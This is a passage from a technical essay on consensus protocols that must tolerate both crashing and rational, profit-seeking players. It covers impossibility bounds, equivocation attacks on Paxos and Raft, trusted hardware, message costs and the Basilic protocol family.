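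k + |A| ≥ n − t and k + |B| ≥ n − t.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2k + |A| + |B| ≥ 2(n − t). The left-hand side equals n + k, so the condition becomes

k + 2t ≥ n.

These inequalities hold exactly when A and B each have at most t members, because the coalition and A together are everyone except B, and vice versa. The coalition therefore needs to divide the correct players into two groups, each small enough that the protocol must be able to work without it. Two such groups contain at most 2t players, so the coalition needs at least n − 2t members. This is also the smallest possible overlap between two quorums of n − t players, so a coalition of that size can fill the overlap, leaving no correct player in both quorums.

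Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli conclude directly from their count that the coalition can cause a disagreement. The count shows that the coalition and either A or B together have enough players to decide, but not that A and B would decide different values. The comparison of three runs supplies this step, with A as server 1, B as server 2 and the coalition as server 3. Each coalition member runs two copies of the protocol, one starting from v and the other from w. The v copies communicate with A and with one another, and the w copies communicate with B and with one another. If messages between A and B are slow enough, the players in A decide v as if B had crashed, and those in B decide w as if A had crashed.

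Dwork and colleagues used this construction in 1988 for Byzantine faults, with a lying middle group of at most t players. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, wrote it out for a middle group that can differ in size from the outer groups. They proved that consensus is impossible if t players may fail without sending conflicting messages, for instance by crashing, and at least n − 2t others may equivocate. The argument does not depend on a fixed quorum size, so it also covers protocols such as Flexible Paxos, which uses small quorums for some steps and large ones for others.

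Resilience requires that no coalition profit by deviating under any scheduler, so one scheduler under which a coalition profits is enough to refute it. Suppose the scheduler delays messages between A and B. If the coalition obeys the protocol, the players eventually agree and each member receives the utility of agreement. If the coalition deviates, each member receives g, which is higher, so the protocol is not k-resilient.

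It follows directly that, without a baiting strategy, no consensus protocol is (k,t)-crash-robust when k + 2t ≥ n (Theorem 3.2). A (k,t)-crash-robust protocol is t-crash-immune by definition. It is also k-resilient, because its players must have no reason to deviate even when none of the t potentially faulty players crashes.

The formula includes both classical bounds for partial synchrony as special cases. With k = 0, it becomes 2t ≥ n, the condition under which crashes alone make consensus impossible. With k = t, it becomes 3t ≥ n, the corresponding condition for Byzantine faults.

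The coalition in Lemma 3.1 exploits the protocol's tolerance of crashes, but its attack works even if no player crashes. Real crashes would not reduce the size of the coalition needed. Suppose that c players communicate only with A and the coalition before crashing. They can help A reach a decision but cannot help B, so the conditions are k + c + |A| ≥ n − t and k + |B| ≥ n − t. The coalition, A, B and the c crashed players make up all n players, so the left-hand sides again add up to n + k, which still gives k + 2t ≥ n.

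### What a coalition can do and what it wants

Lemma 3.1 combines a much older numerical threshold with an assumption about players' motives. Lamport's *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (2002) gives the same threshold, n > 2t + k, for systems that must keep making progress despite t failures and preserve agreement despite k malicious players. Lamport called the result approximate because it has exceptions when players have different roles, and noted that earlier work had covered only k = 0 and k = t. Incentives play no part in either Lamport's note or the proof in *Basilic*.

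For the crash setting, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli add the question of whether players with this power would use it, and they answer it through the utilities they assign. The difference between ability and incentive is easier to see in *TRAP* (2021), their companion paper on Byzantine faults. There they first show that the rational and Byzantine players together can always cause a disagreement, and then observe that each rational player gains from it "by definition of the model". If server 3's operator expected to lose more from a collapse in the currency than it could gain by spending its coins twice, it would still be able to lie but would have no reason to.

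Whether consensus is possible can depend on the rational players' motives, even when the limit on the coalition's size stays the same. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) considers coalitions of Byzantine and rational players that make up less than half of all players. If the rational players gain only from disagreement, the paper's protocol achieves consensus as long as fewer than a quarter of all players are Byzantine. The paper also proves an impossibility result for rational players who could also gain from censorship, which means keeping certain transactions out of the ledger. In that result, the coalition is still smaller than half, and fewer than a third of all players are Byzantine.

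The exception for baiting strategies also concerns motives. The coalition still has enough members to cause a disagreement, but with a reward on offer, some of them would rather expose the coalition.

Ordinary punishment by the correct players cannot replace such a reward in this model. Before they decide, the correct players cannot tell that anyone is lying, so they have no reason to punish anyone. Once they have decided on different values, the model sets the coalition members' utility at g, which exceeds the utility of agreement. Only the coalition members know about the plan in time, and they will reveal it only if doing so gives them more utility than carrying it out. The number who must defect depends on the size of the coalition. In the three-server example, server 3 has no accomplice to betray, so a baiting strategy could only reward it for not cheating.

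### Whether one player is always enough

Corollary 3.3 applies the lemma to a single rational player. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli state that a consensus protocol that is t-crash-immune for t < n/2 and has no baiting strategy is not 1-resilient. They put this more strongly in their introduction, writing that no resilience-optimal crash-tolerant protocol can tolerate even one rational player.

The proof supports this when n = 2t + 1. With k = 1, the condition k + 2t ≥ n requires t ≥ (n − 1)/2, and the corollary also requires t < n/2. The only whole number that can satisfy both is (n − 1)/2, which is whole only if n is odd. When n is even, the largest possible t is n/2 − 1, so k + 2t = n − 1, which is one too few. The counting argument then needs two rational players to fill the overlap between two quorums.

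| Number of players, n | Largest t below n/2 | Quorum size, n − t | Smallest coalition that can fill the overlap, n − 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

One rational player can split a system of five players just as it can split a system of three. If player 5 is rational, it can form one quorum with players 1 and 2 and another with players 3 and 4. In a Raft cluster of five servers, one improper vote can cause such a split. Suppose the leader S1 commits an entry that S1, S2 and S3 have stored. S1 and S2 keep running, but their messages to S4 and S5 are slow, and S4 runs for leader. S3 should refuse to vote for S4 because its own log is more up to date, but it votes for S4 anyway. S4 becomes leader with votes from S3, S5 and itself, and puts a different entry in the same position of the log. Once S3 and S5 have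 stored that entry too, S4 commits it, which leaves the cluster with two committed entries for one position.

With four players and t = 1, a single rational player cannot carry out the general attack. Suppose player 4 is rational and the others are correct. Any way player 4 divides them, one group has at least two members. The three-run argument would need a run in which that whole group crashes, but the protocol only has to survive one crash, so it may wait for one of the group's members. Any two quorums of three also share a correct player, who can refuse to support both values. If player 3 is rational too, the attack becomes possible because players 3 and 4 can form one quorum with player 1 and another with player 2. In this case k + 2t = 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the number of players.

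The corollary as worded also fails for four players. Under partial synchrony, four players can run a protocol that tolerates one Byzantine player. This protocol survives any single crash, which is the most any four-player protocol can guarantee. It also preserves agreement whatever one rational player does, so that player gains nothing by deviating, even without rewards. The same conclusion follows from Lemma 4.1 in the same paper, which implies that a protocol that tolerates one Byzantine player also tolerates one crash together with one rational player.

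Corollary 3.3 is therefore broader than its proof supports, and it is false for n = 4 and t = 1. The gap grows as t falls further below n/2. With ten players and t = 1, the corollary implies that a single rational player can gain by breaking the protocol, whereas the counting argument requires a coalition of eight. In the abstract of the December 2021 conference version, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli make only the narrower claim, for k + 2t ≥ n.

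The later paper *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) gives 2h − n as the size of the smallest coalition that can produce two conflicting decisions when each decision takes h votes. With h = n − t, this size is n − 2t, which differs between odd and even numbers of players, since it is one for three or five players and two for four.

For six or more players, the Byzantine protocol no longer settles the even case, because it cannot tolerate n/2 − 1 faults. The impossibility proof leaves open whether some other protocol can withstand one rational player and n/2 − 1 crashes.

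An even number of servers does not make an ordinary crash-tolerant protocol safe either. With four servers, Paxos uses quorums of three. Suppose that servers 1, 2 and 4 accept v under number 1, and server 1 decides v. Server 3 has heard nothing from server 1 and asks for promises under number 3. Server 2 truthfully reports that it accepted v under number 1, but server 4 falsely reports that it accepted w under number 2. Paxos requires server 3 to propose the value with the highest reported number, which is w. Servers 2, 3 and 4 accept w, and server 3 decides w.

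One rational server has again caused a disagreement, even though the two quorums also shared a correct server, server 2. Server 2 reported v, but Paxos gave more weight to server 4's invented report and required no proof of it. The claim about "even one rational player" thus holds for Paxos with four servers, but because of the design of Paxos rather than the number of players.

### What has failed

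The theorem that Dwork and colleagues proved in 1988 remains true, but it does not cover the run in which server 3 lies. For crash faults, the theorem applies to runs in which at least n − t players follow the protocol and the rest do nothing worse than crash. Servers 1 and 2 follow the protocol, which meets the required n − t = 2, but server 3 violates the protocol without crashing.

The guarantee that three servers will agree despite one crash assumes that every running server follows the protocol. Server 3 is running but doesn't follow it, so the guarantee no longer applies.

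## The assumptions behind the impossibility

Server 3 can split the three-server system only because several conditions hold. Servers 1 and 2 cannot distinguish a slow message from a missing one. The protocol has to be safe under every pattern of delays, including the one that suits server 3 best. Server 3 can tell the other two servers different things about itself, and in the model of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, sending messages does not reduce its payoff. A known bound on delays, or hardware that prevents lying, can remove the impossibility. But if sending messages reduces a player's payoff, robustness becomes impossible for any number of players.

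### When players know how long a message can take

If the servers know a bound Δ on message delays, silence beyond Δ proves that the sender has crashed. Server 1 can then tell the run in which server 2 crashes from the run in which server 3 lies, so the argument comparing the three runs no longer holds.

If the servers also sign their messages, they can catch the lie before they decide. Suppose server 3 sends a signed v to server 1 and a signed w to server 2. Servers 1 and 2, which are correct, forward what they received to each other, and within another Δ each holds both v and w with server 3's signature. A correct server signs only one proposal, so servers 1 and 2 disregard server 3 and choose between their own two proposals by a fixed rule, such as taking the one from the server with the lower number. Without signatures, if server 2 reported that server 3 proposed w, server 1 could not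 tell which of them was lying.

A liar could send its second value too late for anyone to forward it. Dolev and Strong's broadcast protocol protects against this. If up to k + t players may lie or crash, the protocol runs for k + t + 1 rounds, and a value that arrives in round r counts only if r different players have signed it. A value that counts in the last round therefore carries at least one correct player's signature, and that player has already sent the value to everyone who had not yet signed it. If every player broadcasts its proposal this way, all correct players get the same list of proposals and can apply the same rule to it.

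The condition k + 2t < n is then no longer needed. The correct players finish after a fixed number of rounds and agree, however many others crash or lie. In *A Theory of BAR Games*, Clement and colleagues proved that Dolev and Strong's protocol is (k,t)-robust as long as sending messages doesn't reduce a player's payoff.

Groce, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, showed that knowing the coalition's preferences can also help. In their synchronous model, the players must agree on a single bit. One adversary controls a coalition of up to k players, and the rest are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol and don't crash. Validity is stricter than before and requires honest players who all start with the same bit to decide that bit. Agreement with this validity condition is impossible against an adversary with unknown aims once k reaches n/2.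 If half the players start with 0, the other half start with 1 and everybody follows the protocol, neither half can rule out that the other is the coalition. Each half would then have to decide its own bit, so they would disagree.

The adversary ranks three outcomes: agreement on 0, agreement on 1, and disagreement. Suppose the designer knows that the adversary likes disagreement most and agreement on 0 least. Each player sends its bit by detectable broadcast, a procedure that either gives all honest players the same bit or makes them all abort. If every broadcast succeeds and all the bits match, the players decide that bit. Otherwise they decide 0.

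The adversary cannot cause a disagreement, because the honest players always end up with the same information. It can force an abort, but that is the outcome it likes least. Its best plan is to let the honest players' broadcasts through and have its own players send 1. If all honest players proposed 1, the result is 1. If they all proposed 0, the bits differ and the result is 0, so validity holds. Detectable broadcast has a small chance of error, but the designer knows the utilities and can make that chance too small to be worth exploiting.

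Groce and colleagues found that the size of the coalition they could tolerate depends heavily on what the designer knows. The table gives their limits; n/3 is the classical limit for players who have not set up signatures in advance.

| What the designer knows about the coalition | Consensus | Broadcast by one sender |
|---|---|---|
| All its utilities | k < n | k < n |
| Only that it likes disagreement most | k < n/3 | k < n/3 |
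| Only that it likes disagreement least | k < n/2 | k < n |

A designer who knows only that the coalition wants disagreement does not know which bit to threaten it with, so treating the coalition as rational does not help. Even the limit k < n in the top row does not hold in a system with crashes. In the simplest version of the protocol, players decide the punishing bit unless they receive the same bit from everyone. If all players propose 1 and one crashes before sending anything, the others decide 0, which nobody proposed.

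Synchrony does not remove every difficulty with rational players either. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recount that Bei and colleagues added crashes to a synchronous model and found that no protocol tolerates even two colluding rational players and one crash if the colluders can exchange messages after each round. These players manipulate the protocol to suit their own preferences, so preventing disagreement is not enough to make them follow it.

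Synchrony can also make protocols slow, because Δ often has to be very large, as Ben-David and Nayak (2021) point out in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*. If a designer picks a smaller Δ and messages between servers 1 and 2 take longer than that, each treats the other as crashed, and server 3 regains its opportunity.

### When the liar has to guess the delays

The impossibility proof needs only one pattern of delays that favours the coalition. A real operator would usually have to decide whether to lie before knowing how long messages will take. Let p be the probability, in that operator's estimation, that messages between servers 1 and 2 are slow enough for the attack to work. Suppose the operator's utility is 1 for agreement, 10 for a successful disagreement and −5 for a failed attempt that the others detect. Lying then pays if

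10p − 5(1 − p) > 1,

which simplifies to 15p > 6, or p > 0.4. If a failed attempt instead goes undetected and the servers agree as usual, lying pays if

10p + 1(1 − p) > 1,

which holds for every p above zero. The operator has nothing to lose by trying.

A crash-tolerant protocol without signatures fits the undetected case. In the Paxos attack, server 3 has accepted v but tells server 2 that it has accepted nothing. If server 1's messages are fast enough, server 2 hears in time that server 1 accepted v, so it has to propose v, and the servers agree. Server 2 can't detect the lie, because it would have received the same two reports if v had reached only server 1.

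Even if the two correct servers later compared the messages they had received, they could not prove who had lied, because authentication between pairs of players proves who sent a message only to its direct recipient. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the blockchain protocol Tendermint, explain that two conflicting votes signed by the same player prove its guilt to anyone.

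Signatures would expose server 3 in this example. It would have signed both its acceptance of v under number 1 and a promise for number 2 that reports no acceptance. A correct server never signs both, because if it accepts v first, it reports the acceptance in its promise, and if it promises first, it refuses number 1.

Signatures are less useful in a protocol whose players do not report what they accepted earlier. In Tendermint, a player who has committed to one block can later support another without the votes that would justify the change. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi call this amnesia and note that the signed votes alone do not prove it. The votes come from different rounds, and some changes of vote between rounds are legitimate.

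Occasional detection deters lying much less than certain detection does. If the others catch one failed attempt in ten, a failed attempt is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 on average. A player then gains by lying if 10p + 0.4(1 − p) > 1, so the threshold for p falls from 0.4 to 0.0625.

The operator can also wait to lie until a split is likely. Suppose the network splits in 1% of runs and that server 2, having missed the decision for v, then always asks for promises for a rival value. Suppose it also does so in 1% of the other runs, for unrelated reasons. In 10,000 runs, server 3 receives about 100 such requests during a split and 99 at other times. When a request arrives, the probability of a split is therefore about 0.5, which exceeds 0.4. An operator who would lose by lying in every run therefore gains if it lies only when a request arrives, even if the others detect every failure.

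A heavier loss raises the threshold. If a detected failure carries a loss of d, lying is worthwhile only if p > (1 + d)/(10 + d), so a loss of 80 would deter an operator who puts the chance of success below 90%. But no penalty for failed attempts deters an operator who is certain to succeed. The impossibility proof assumes this certainty, because the scheduler can delay the messages between the two groups for as long as necessary.

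This pessimism is partly justified for blockchains. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli adopt partial synchrony because attackers often target blockchain networks and cause unexpected delays. An operator who can slow the connection between two other servers does not need to guess p.

Replacing certainty with probabilities therefore helps only protocols that detect and penalize failed attempts, and only while splits are hard to predict. In ordinary Paxos, a player with these utilities should still lie at any positive p.

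### Hardware that prevents conflicting messages

Preventing server 3 from equivocating also stops the attack, even with the delays unchanged. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) attributes the usual requirement of n > 3t for Byzantine faults to equivocation. With a broadcast channel that delivers the same messages to everyone, n > 2t is sufficient.

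On an ordinary network, designers can give each machine a small trusted component that its operator cannot alter. One such component, attested append-only memory, keeps a log with numbered slots. Before sending a message, a player writes it into a slot and receives an attestation, a proof of what the slot contains. Nobody can change a slot once it is full. A simpler component, TrInc, needs little more than a counter and a key. It attaches a number to each message and never attests two messages with the same number. Such designs assume that the trusted component can fail only by crashing, as *uBFT* (2022) notes.

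A counter blocks the attack in which server 3 runs two copies of the protocol, provided that recipients require every number. The first message of each copy would need number 1, but the component attests only one message with that number. If server 3 starts the other copy at number 2, server 2 will not act on the message because it never received number 1.

Designers had believed that this kind of hardware reduced the number of players needed to tolerate t Byzantine faults from 3t + 1 to 2t + 1. In *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved that the hardware is not enough on its own in an asynchronous network. The players also need transferable signatures, which let the recipient of a message prove to others which player sent it, though signatures alone are not enough either. The proofs concern a weaker task than consensus called reliable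 broadcast, in which one player sends a value and the others must not deliver different values.

Signatures alone are not enough because the correct players act before they can compare what the liar has signed, as happened with servers 1 and 2. *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) gives a three-player version of both proofs, which shows why a counter alone is not enough either.

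Suppose the sender, A, broadcasts m, but its message to C is delayed. B falsely tells C that A sent m′. B's trusted component attests this message because B has not contradicted itself, and C cannot check what A sent. C also cannot wait until it hears from A, because A might have sent m′ to B and then crashed after B delivered it. C therefore delivers m′, while A delivers m. Decentralized Thoughts adds that A could have avoided the disagreement by waiting to hear from C. The post leaves open whether a weaker form of broadcast is possible with 2t + 1 players and no transferable signatures.

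With both tools, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates t crashes into one that tolerates t Byzantine faults, without adding players or messages. Each player uses the trusted component to number its outgoing messages, and attaches its entire history of signed messages sent and received to each one. The recipient starts a fresh copy of the sender's program, feeds it the messages the sender received, and checks that it produces the messages the sender claims to have sent. It then checks the messages inside that history in the same way. If any check fails, the recipient ignores the message.

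Server 2 needs the histories to catch server 3's false report in Paxos. Suppose server 3 accepts v in message 5, then tells server 2 in message 6 that it has accepted nothing. The two messages have different numbers, so a counter alone would attest both. Under the conversion, message 6 must come with messages 1 to 5. Server 2 replays them, finds the acceptance of v and rejects the report.

The improper vote in the Raft cluster is a similar case. Server S3 votes only once in the new term, so it does not equivocate, but given its own log, it should have refused. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* calls this evasion, which means sending a message that the protocol does not allow, given what the player has received. Evasion is harder to detect than equivocation when the network is not synchronous, because the proof depends on everything the player knew at the time.

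### Whether the hardware restores the bound

For the rational players in the impossibility theorem, this combination restores n ≥ 2t + 1. After the conversion, server 3 can send only messages that a correct server in its position could have sent. It can still stay silent, delay its messages or act as if it never received a message, but Paxos preserves agreement no matter how many messages are lost. The operator therefore cannot obtain the utility of 10. Because it prefers agreement to a protocol that never terminates, it also has no reason to stay silent. The same reasoning applies to any number of rational players, as long as at most t others crash.

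This goes further than the theorem of Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, which limits the total number of Byzantine players to t. If one of three servers crashes and another is Byzantine, the Byzantine server can block the decision by sending no messages. A rational server that wants a decision will take part, so the protocol terminates, and the hardware prevents the server from causing a disagreement.

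The restored bound applies to the usual form of validity, which lets the players decide a value that any player proposed. Ben-David and Nayak report that if only correct players' values count, every asynchronous or partially synchronous protocol needs n > 3t, even when players can only crash.

Checking complete histories also takes a lot of work. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues call their own method impractical, and suggest reusing earlier checks and letting players agree on checkpoints so that they need not start from the beginning each time. *TNIC* (2025) builds the two required properties into a trusted network card to convert existing crash-tolerant systems. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) instead describes running the entire consensus program inside a protected area of the processor. An operator can then switch the program off but cannot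 change what it reports, so ordinary Paxos or Raft is sufficient, but the players must trust much more code.

All these designs depend on every player's hardware being sound. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols* warns that they fail if even one node is fully Byzantine, including its trusted component. Sound hardware is easier to assume when faults are accidental than when players are rational. An operator who could earn 10 from a disagreement has a reason to spend money on breaking the component, and has possession of the machine. The designer has to assume that breaking the component costs more than the operator could gain.

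Trusted logs and counters also do not prevent message delays. Ben-David and Nayak explain that synchrony is the stronger assumption, because guaranteed delivery lets players detect equivocation, while a log only prevents it. They show that hardware based on shared memory provides a guarantee between the two. Each player has a register that only it can write to and everyone can read. In every round, the player writes its message to its register and then reads all the others.

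In such a round, at least one of any two correct players sees the other's message, because whichever writes later reads after both have written. With registers of this kind, servers 1 and 2 could not both decide unaware of each other. But they would need memory that both can reach even while their messages to each other are slow. Trusted logs and counters cannot provide the same guarantee when more than one player may fail.

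### When messages cost something

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that communication and computation have almost no effect on the players' utility. This makes the protocol designer's task easier, because if sending messages lowered utility, a player with no interest in causing a disagreement might still deviate by not sending them.

In a 2006 technical report, Clement and colleagues proved that (k,t)-robustness is impossible in this setting for every k and t above zero. Their theorem assumes that any single player may crash without preventing the desired result, that sending a message has a cost, and that at least one player must send a message to another to achieve the result.

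In any protocol that achieves the result, some player i sends a message to some player j, by the last condition. Suppose that i is rational and that j has crashed before the start. If i leaves out its messages to j, the outcome is the same, because j would neither have read them nor replied. Player i saves the cost of the messages, so it gains by deviating. A robust protocol allows no such gain under any pattern of faults, so the protocol is not robust.

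The only fault in this argument is a crash, so it also rules out (k,t)-crash-robustness. The argument does not depend on n. With a thousand players, one rational player and one possible crash, k + 2t < n holds easily, but a protocol with costly messages still cannot be robust.

The theorem depends in large part on how strict the definition is. Player i gains by leaving out a message to j only if j has crashed, which i normally does not know. Suppose sending the message lowers i's utility by 0.001, j has crashed with probability 1%, and leaving the message out ruins a result worth 1 if j has not crashed. Leaving it out gains 0.001 but loses 0.99 on average, so a player who weighs probabilities sends the message. The looser condition of ε-(k,t)-robustness would also tolerate deviations that gain a player less than ε.

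In a protocol built to survive faults, many messages are redundant, and a player may be able to omit them without risk even when the recipient is running. The lazy player in Dolev and Strong's broadcast protocol does this. Clement and colleagues showed that it benefits from doing so whenever n > t + 2, even if it considers only the worst case. With a hundred players and t = 2, a lazy leader sends its value to three players instead of 99.

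Agreement can fail when all the rational players are lazy. Suppose there are five players and t = 2. The leader, R, sends its value to three players, two of whom are Byzantine and never forward it. The third, P, has seen only R's signature and forwards the value to two other players, which it believes is enough. If P picks the same two Byzantine players, the last player, G, never receives the value. R and P deliver it, while G concludes that the leader is faulty.

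Nobody in this example wanted a disagreement. In the model of Clement and colleagues, players receive no benefit from a broadcast that violates agreement.

Costs can also prevent a decision. *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) studies a synchronous committee whose members pay to check a block and to send a vote. If a block needs several votes and nobody else votes, a member who votes pays the cost without changing the outcome. Staying silent can therefore be an equilibrium, in which no block is accepted. If accepting an invalid block would cost the players enough, there is also an equilibrium in which they accept exactly the valid blocks. In that equilibrium, some players check the block because they know that an invalid one may be accepted if they don't.

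Clement and colleagues repaired the broadcast protocol by making missing messages detectable. In their version, players take turns leading an endless series of broadcasts. In each broadcast, every player must send every other player exactly two value messages, using dummy messages if it has fewer than two values to pass on. If the leader fails to send a value, the others must send one another an additional message that takes a lot of resources to send. The resources required for each type of message are set so that no player saves any by sending dummies in place of useful messages or by losing partners. A player who receives an unexpected sequence of messages permanently stops communicating with the sender.

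For cautious players, following the repaired protocol is a Nash equilibrium if they gain more utility from the broadcasts than they lose by sending messages. But the repair depends on synchrony, because a player must know when a message is overdue. Under partial synchrony, it would permanently cut off players whose messages were merely slow.

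## How many rational players and crashes can be tolerated together

The impossibility proof rules out every combination with k + 2t ≥ n, so only combinations with n > k + 2t might work. Each additional crash raises this lower bound on n by two, and each additional rational player who wants a disagreement raises it by one.

Tolerating one more crash requires more additional players than tolerating one more rational player, even though a crashed player never lies. To survive another crash, a protocol must be able to decide with one player fewer, so every quorum loses a member. Two quorums of n − t players share at least n − 2t members, and this minimum overlap shrinks by two whenever t rises by one. In the model of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, a rational player prefers agreement to a protocol that never terminates, so it keeps taking part. The quorums can therefore stay the same size, and the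 rational player fills only one place in the overlap. If the overlap has more than k members, at least one of them is outside the coalition of k rational players.

The table gives the largest number of rational players, k, that the inequality allows. A dash means no protocol can survive that many crashes.

| Crashes, t | 4 players | 7 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
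| 2 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 |

Ten players might therefore tolerate three crashes and three rational players at once, with only four correct players. A designer who treated both the crashing and the rational players as Byzantine could tolerate only three in total. Seven players can tolerate either three crashes and no rational players, or two crashes and two rational players.

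### Checking claims about earlier votes

The table shows only which combinations the impossibility proof does not rule out, and ordinary Paxos does not achieve them. For example, four players with t = 1 and k = 1 satisfy the inequality, but one rational server could cause disagreement in the four-server Paxos system by reporting an acceptance that never happened.

Protocols for Byzantine faults prevent this by requiring evidence. In the usual scheme, described in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019), players vote in numbered turns and sign their votes. Signed votes from a quorum for the same value form a certificate. A player who sees a certificate locks the value and votes a second time. The value is decided once a quorum has cast second votes. A new leader collects reports from a quorum before proposing. Any player who reports a lock must attach the certificate,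 and the leader must propose the value with the most recent certificate.

Suppose six players must tolerate two crashes and player 6 is rational. Quorums have four members, so any two quorums share at least two members. In turn 1, players 1, 2, 3 and 6 lock v, and player 1 decides v. Messages from players 1 and 2 then become slow, so the next leader, player 4, hears only from players 3, 5 and 6 and itself. Player 3 reports its lock on v and attaches the certificate. If player 6 claims to have no lock, player 3's report still forces the leader to propose v. To claim a more recent lock on w, player 6 needs four signed votes for w. Players 1, 2 and 3 will not vote for w while they are locked on v, so player 6 can get at most three votes, from players 4 and 5 and itself.

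If players 1 and 2 crash, a quorum needs all four remaining players, including player 6. Player 6 could block the decision by staying silent, but it votes because it prefers agreement to no decision. The six players can therefore tolerate two crashes and one rational player, which answers a question that the impossibility proof left open for even numbers of players.

The same reasoning covers every pair in the table. For agreement, the designer can treat the k rational players as Byzantine, because any two quorums share more than k members, and so share at least one player outside the rational group who follows the protocol for as long as it runs. For termination, the designer can treat the rational players as correct, because n − t players will take part. No coalition can cause a disagreement, so the best outcome available to its members is agreement, which they get by following the protocol.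 The bound n > k + 2t can therefore be reached with signatures and free messages.

### Players who attack only agreement

Malkhi and colleagues built their model on this split between agreement and termination. They define an alive-but-corrupt player as one that will do anything to cause a disagreement but helps the others decide if it cannot. They reason that an attacker can profit from spending coins twice but usually gains nothing by halting the system, and may even lose the fees it earns for running the system.

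Their model has no separate category for crashes, so a crashed player counts as Byzantine. With quorums of n − t, the overlap must then exceed k + t instead of k, which gives n > k + 3t. Under this formula, a group of ten that must tolerate three crashes can include no rational players, while the table allows three. The stricter formula ensures that the overlap contains a player who is neither corrupt nor crashed. This is unnecessary for pure crashes, because a crashed player told the truth until it stopped.

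Flexible BFT, the paper's protocol design, also lets each client, a user who relies on the ledger without voting on it, choose how to balance tolerance of Byzantine players against tolerance of alive-but-corrupt ones. Suppose that 100 players form certificates with 70 votes. A client who waits for 70 votes in each round before treating a payment as final is safe with 30 Byzantine and 9 alive-but-corrupt players. One who waits for 80 votes is safe with 20 Byzantine and 29 alive-but-corrupt players. For each extra vote, the client tolerates one fewer Byzantine player and two more alive-but-corrupt ones. A client might wait for more votes on a payment of $1 million than on one of $5, because more players may be willing to collude over the larger sum.

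The alive-but-corrupt model assumes this behaviour instead of deriving it from utilities, and Malkhi and colleagues leave the analysis of incentives open. Their proof of termination assumes that every client has chosen a suitable quorum, because the model does not specify what corrupt players do if they can deceive some clients but not others. *Orcaella*, a 2026 protocol, still uses the model and lets clients tolerate additional alive-but-corrupt players by waiting two more message delays.

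Under the utilities of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, rational players who know that n > k + 2t behave like alive-but-corrupt players, because they know an attack would fail. Players who overestimate their coalition may attack anyway. Suppose ten players use quorums of seven, three have crashed and three belong to a coalition. The four correct players need all three coalition votes to decide. If the coalition sends votes for v to two of them and votes for w to the other two, neither value gets seven votes and the protocol stalls.

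In *ZLB* (2020), Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli objected to the alive-but-corrupt model, arguing that a player can't easily tell whether its coalition is large enough. They introduced deceitful players, who may attack without knowing whether they will succeed, but still assumed that a deceitful player whose attacks keep failing would eventually behave. In *Basilic*, they dropped this assumption and allowed deceitful players to keep attacking forever.

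### How Basilic reaches the bound

*Basilic* distinguishes three kinds of faulty player. A deceitful player sends conflicting messages that could contribute to a disagreement, and otherwise follows the protocol. A benign player never sends such messages but may crash, send outdated messages or break the protocol in other ways that threaten only termination. A Byzantine player may do anything. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign players, consensus under partial synchrony is possible exactly when

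n > 3t + d + 2q.

With no Byzantine players this becomes n > d + 2q, which has the same form as n > k + 2t.

The protocols in the Basilic family prevent stalling by expelling players who equivocate. Players sign every important message. If a player can't finish a step before its timer runs out, it sends everyone the signed messages it has collected for that step. The players compare these messages, and two conflicting ones from the same sender prove that the sender equivocated. They then remove the sender, lower the quorum size by one and check whether they now have enough votes.

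In the stalled example, the four correct players expose all three coalition members, so the quorum size falls from seven to four. Four correct players are left, which is just enough. Lowering the quorum does not endanger agreement. Suppose that the initial quorum size is h and the players have expelled x deceitful players. Two quorums of h − x among the remaining n − x players share at least

2(h − x) − (n − x) = 2h − n − x

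members. The protocol starts with 2h − n > d, so this overlap is larger than d − x, the number of deceitful players still taking part.

The fault definitions in *Basilic* do not exactly match crashes and rational players. Its benign faults include crashes as well as other faults, so a protocol that tolerates q benign players also tolerates q crashes.

The match between deceitful and rational players is looser. A rational player can equivocate and then crash, for example, which the definition of a deceitful player excludes. In *Basilic*, a player who does this is Byzantine and counts as three units toward the fault bound instead of one. But the difference matters only for termination. Basilic preserves agreement whenever d + t < 2h − n, a condition that treats deceitful and Byzantine players alike, so a rational coalition cannot cause a disagreement by any means if k < 2h − n. It could still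 stall the protocol, but its members would lose by doing so because they prefer a decision. Basilic therefore reaches the bound for rational players as well, even though its definition of deceitful players doesn't cover everything they can do.

Designers still have to choose the threshold h before the system starts. Termination requires h ≤ n − t − q, and agreement requires h > (n + d + t)/2. With ten players and no Byzantine faults, h = 6 tolerates four benign players and one deceitful one, while h = 9 tolerates one benign player and seven deceitful ones. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend lower thresholds for data centres, where machines mostly fail by accident, and higher ones for blockchains, where participants can profit from disagreement.

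### Exchanging a Byzantine player for a liar and a crash

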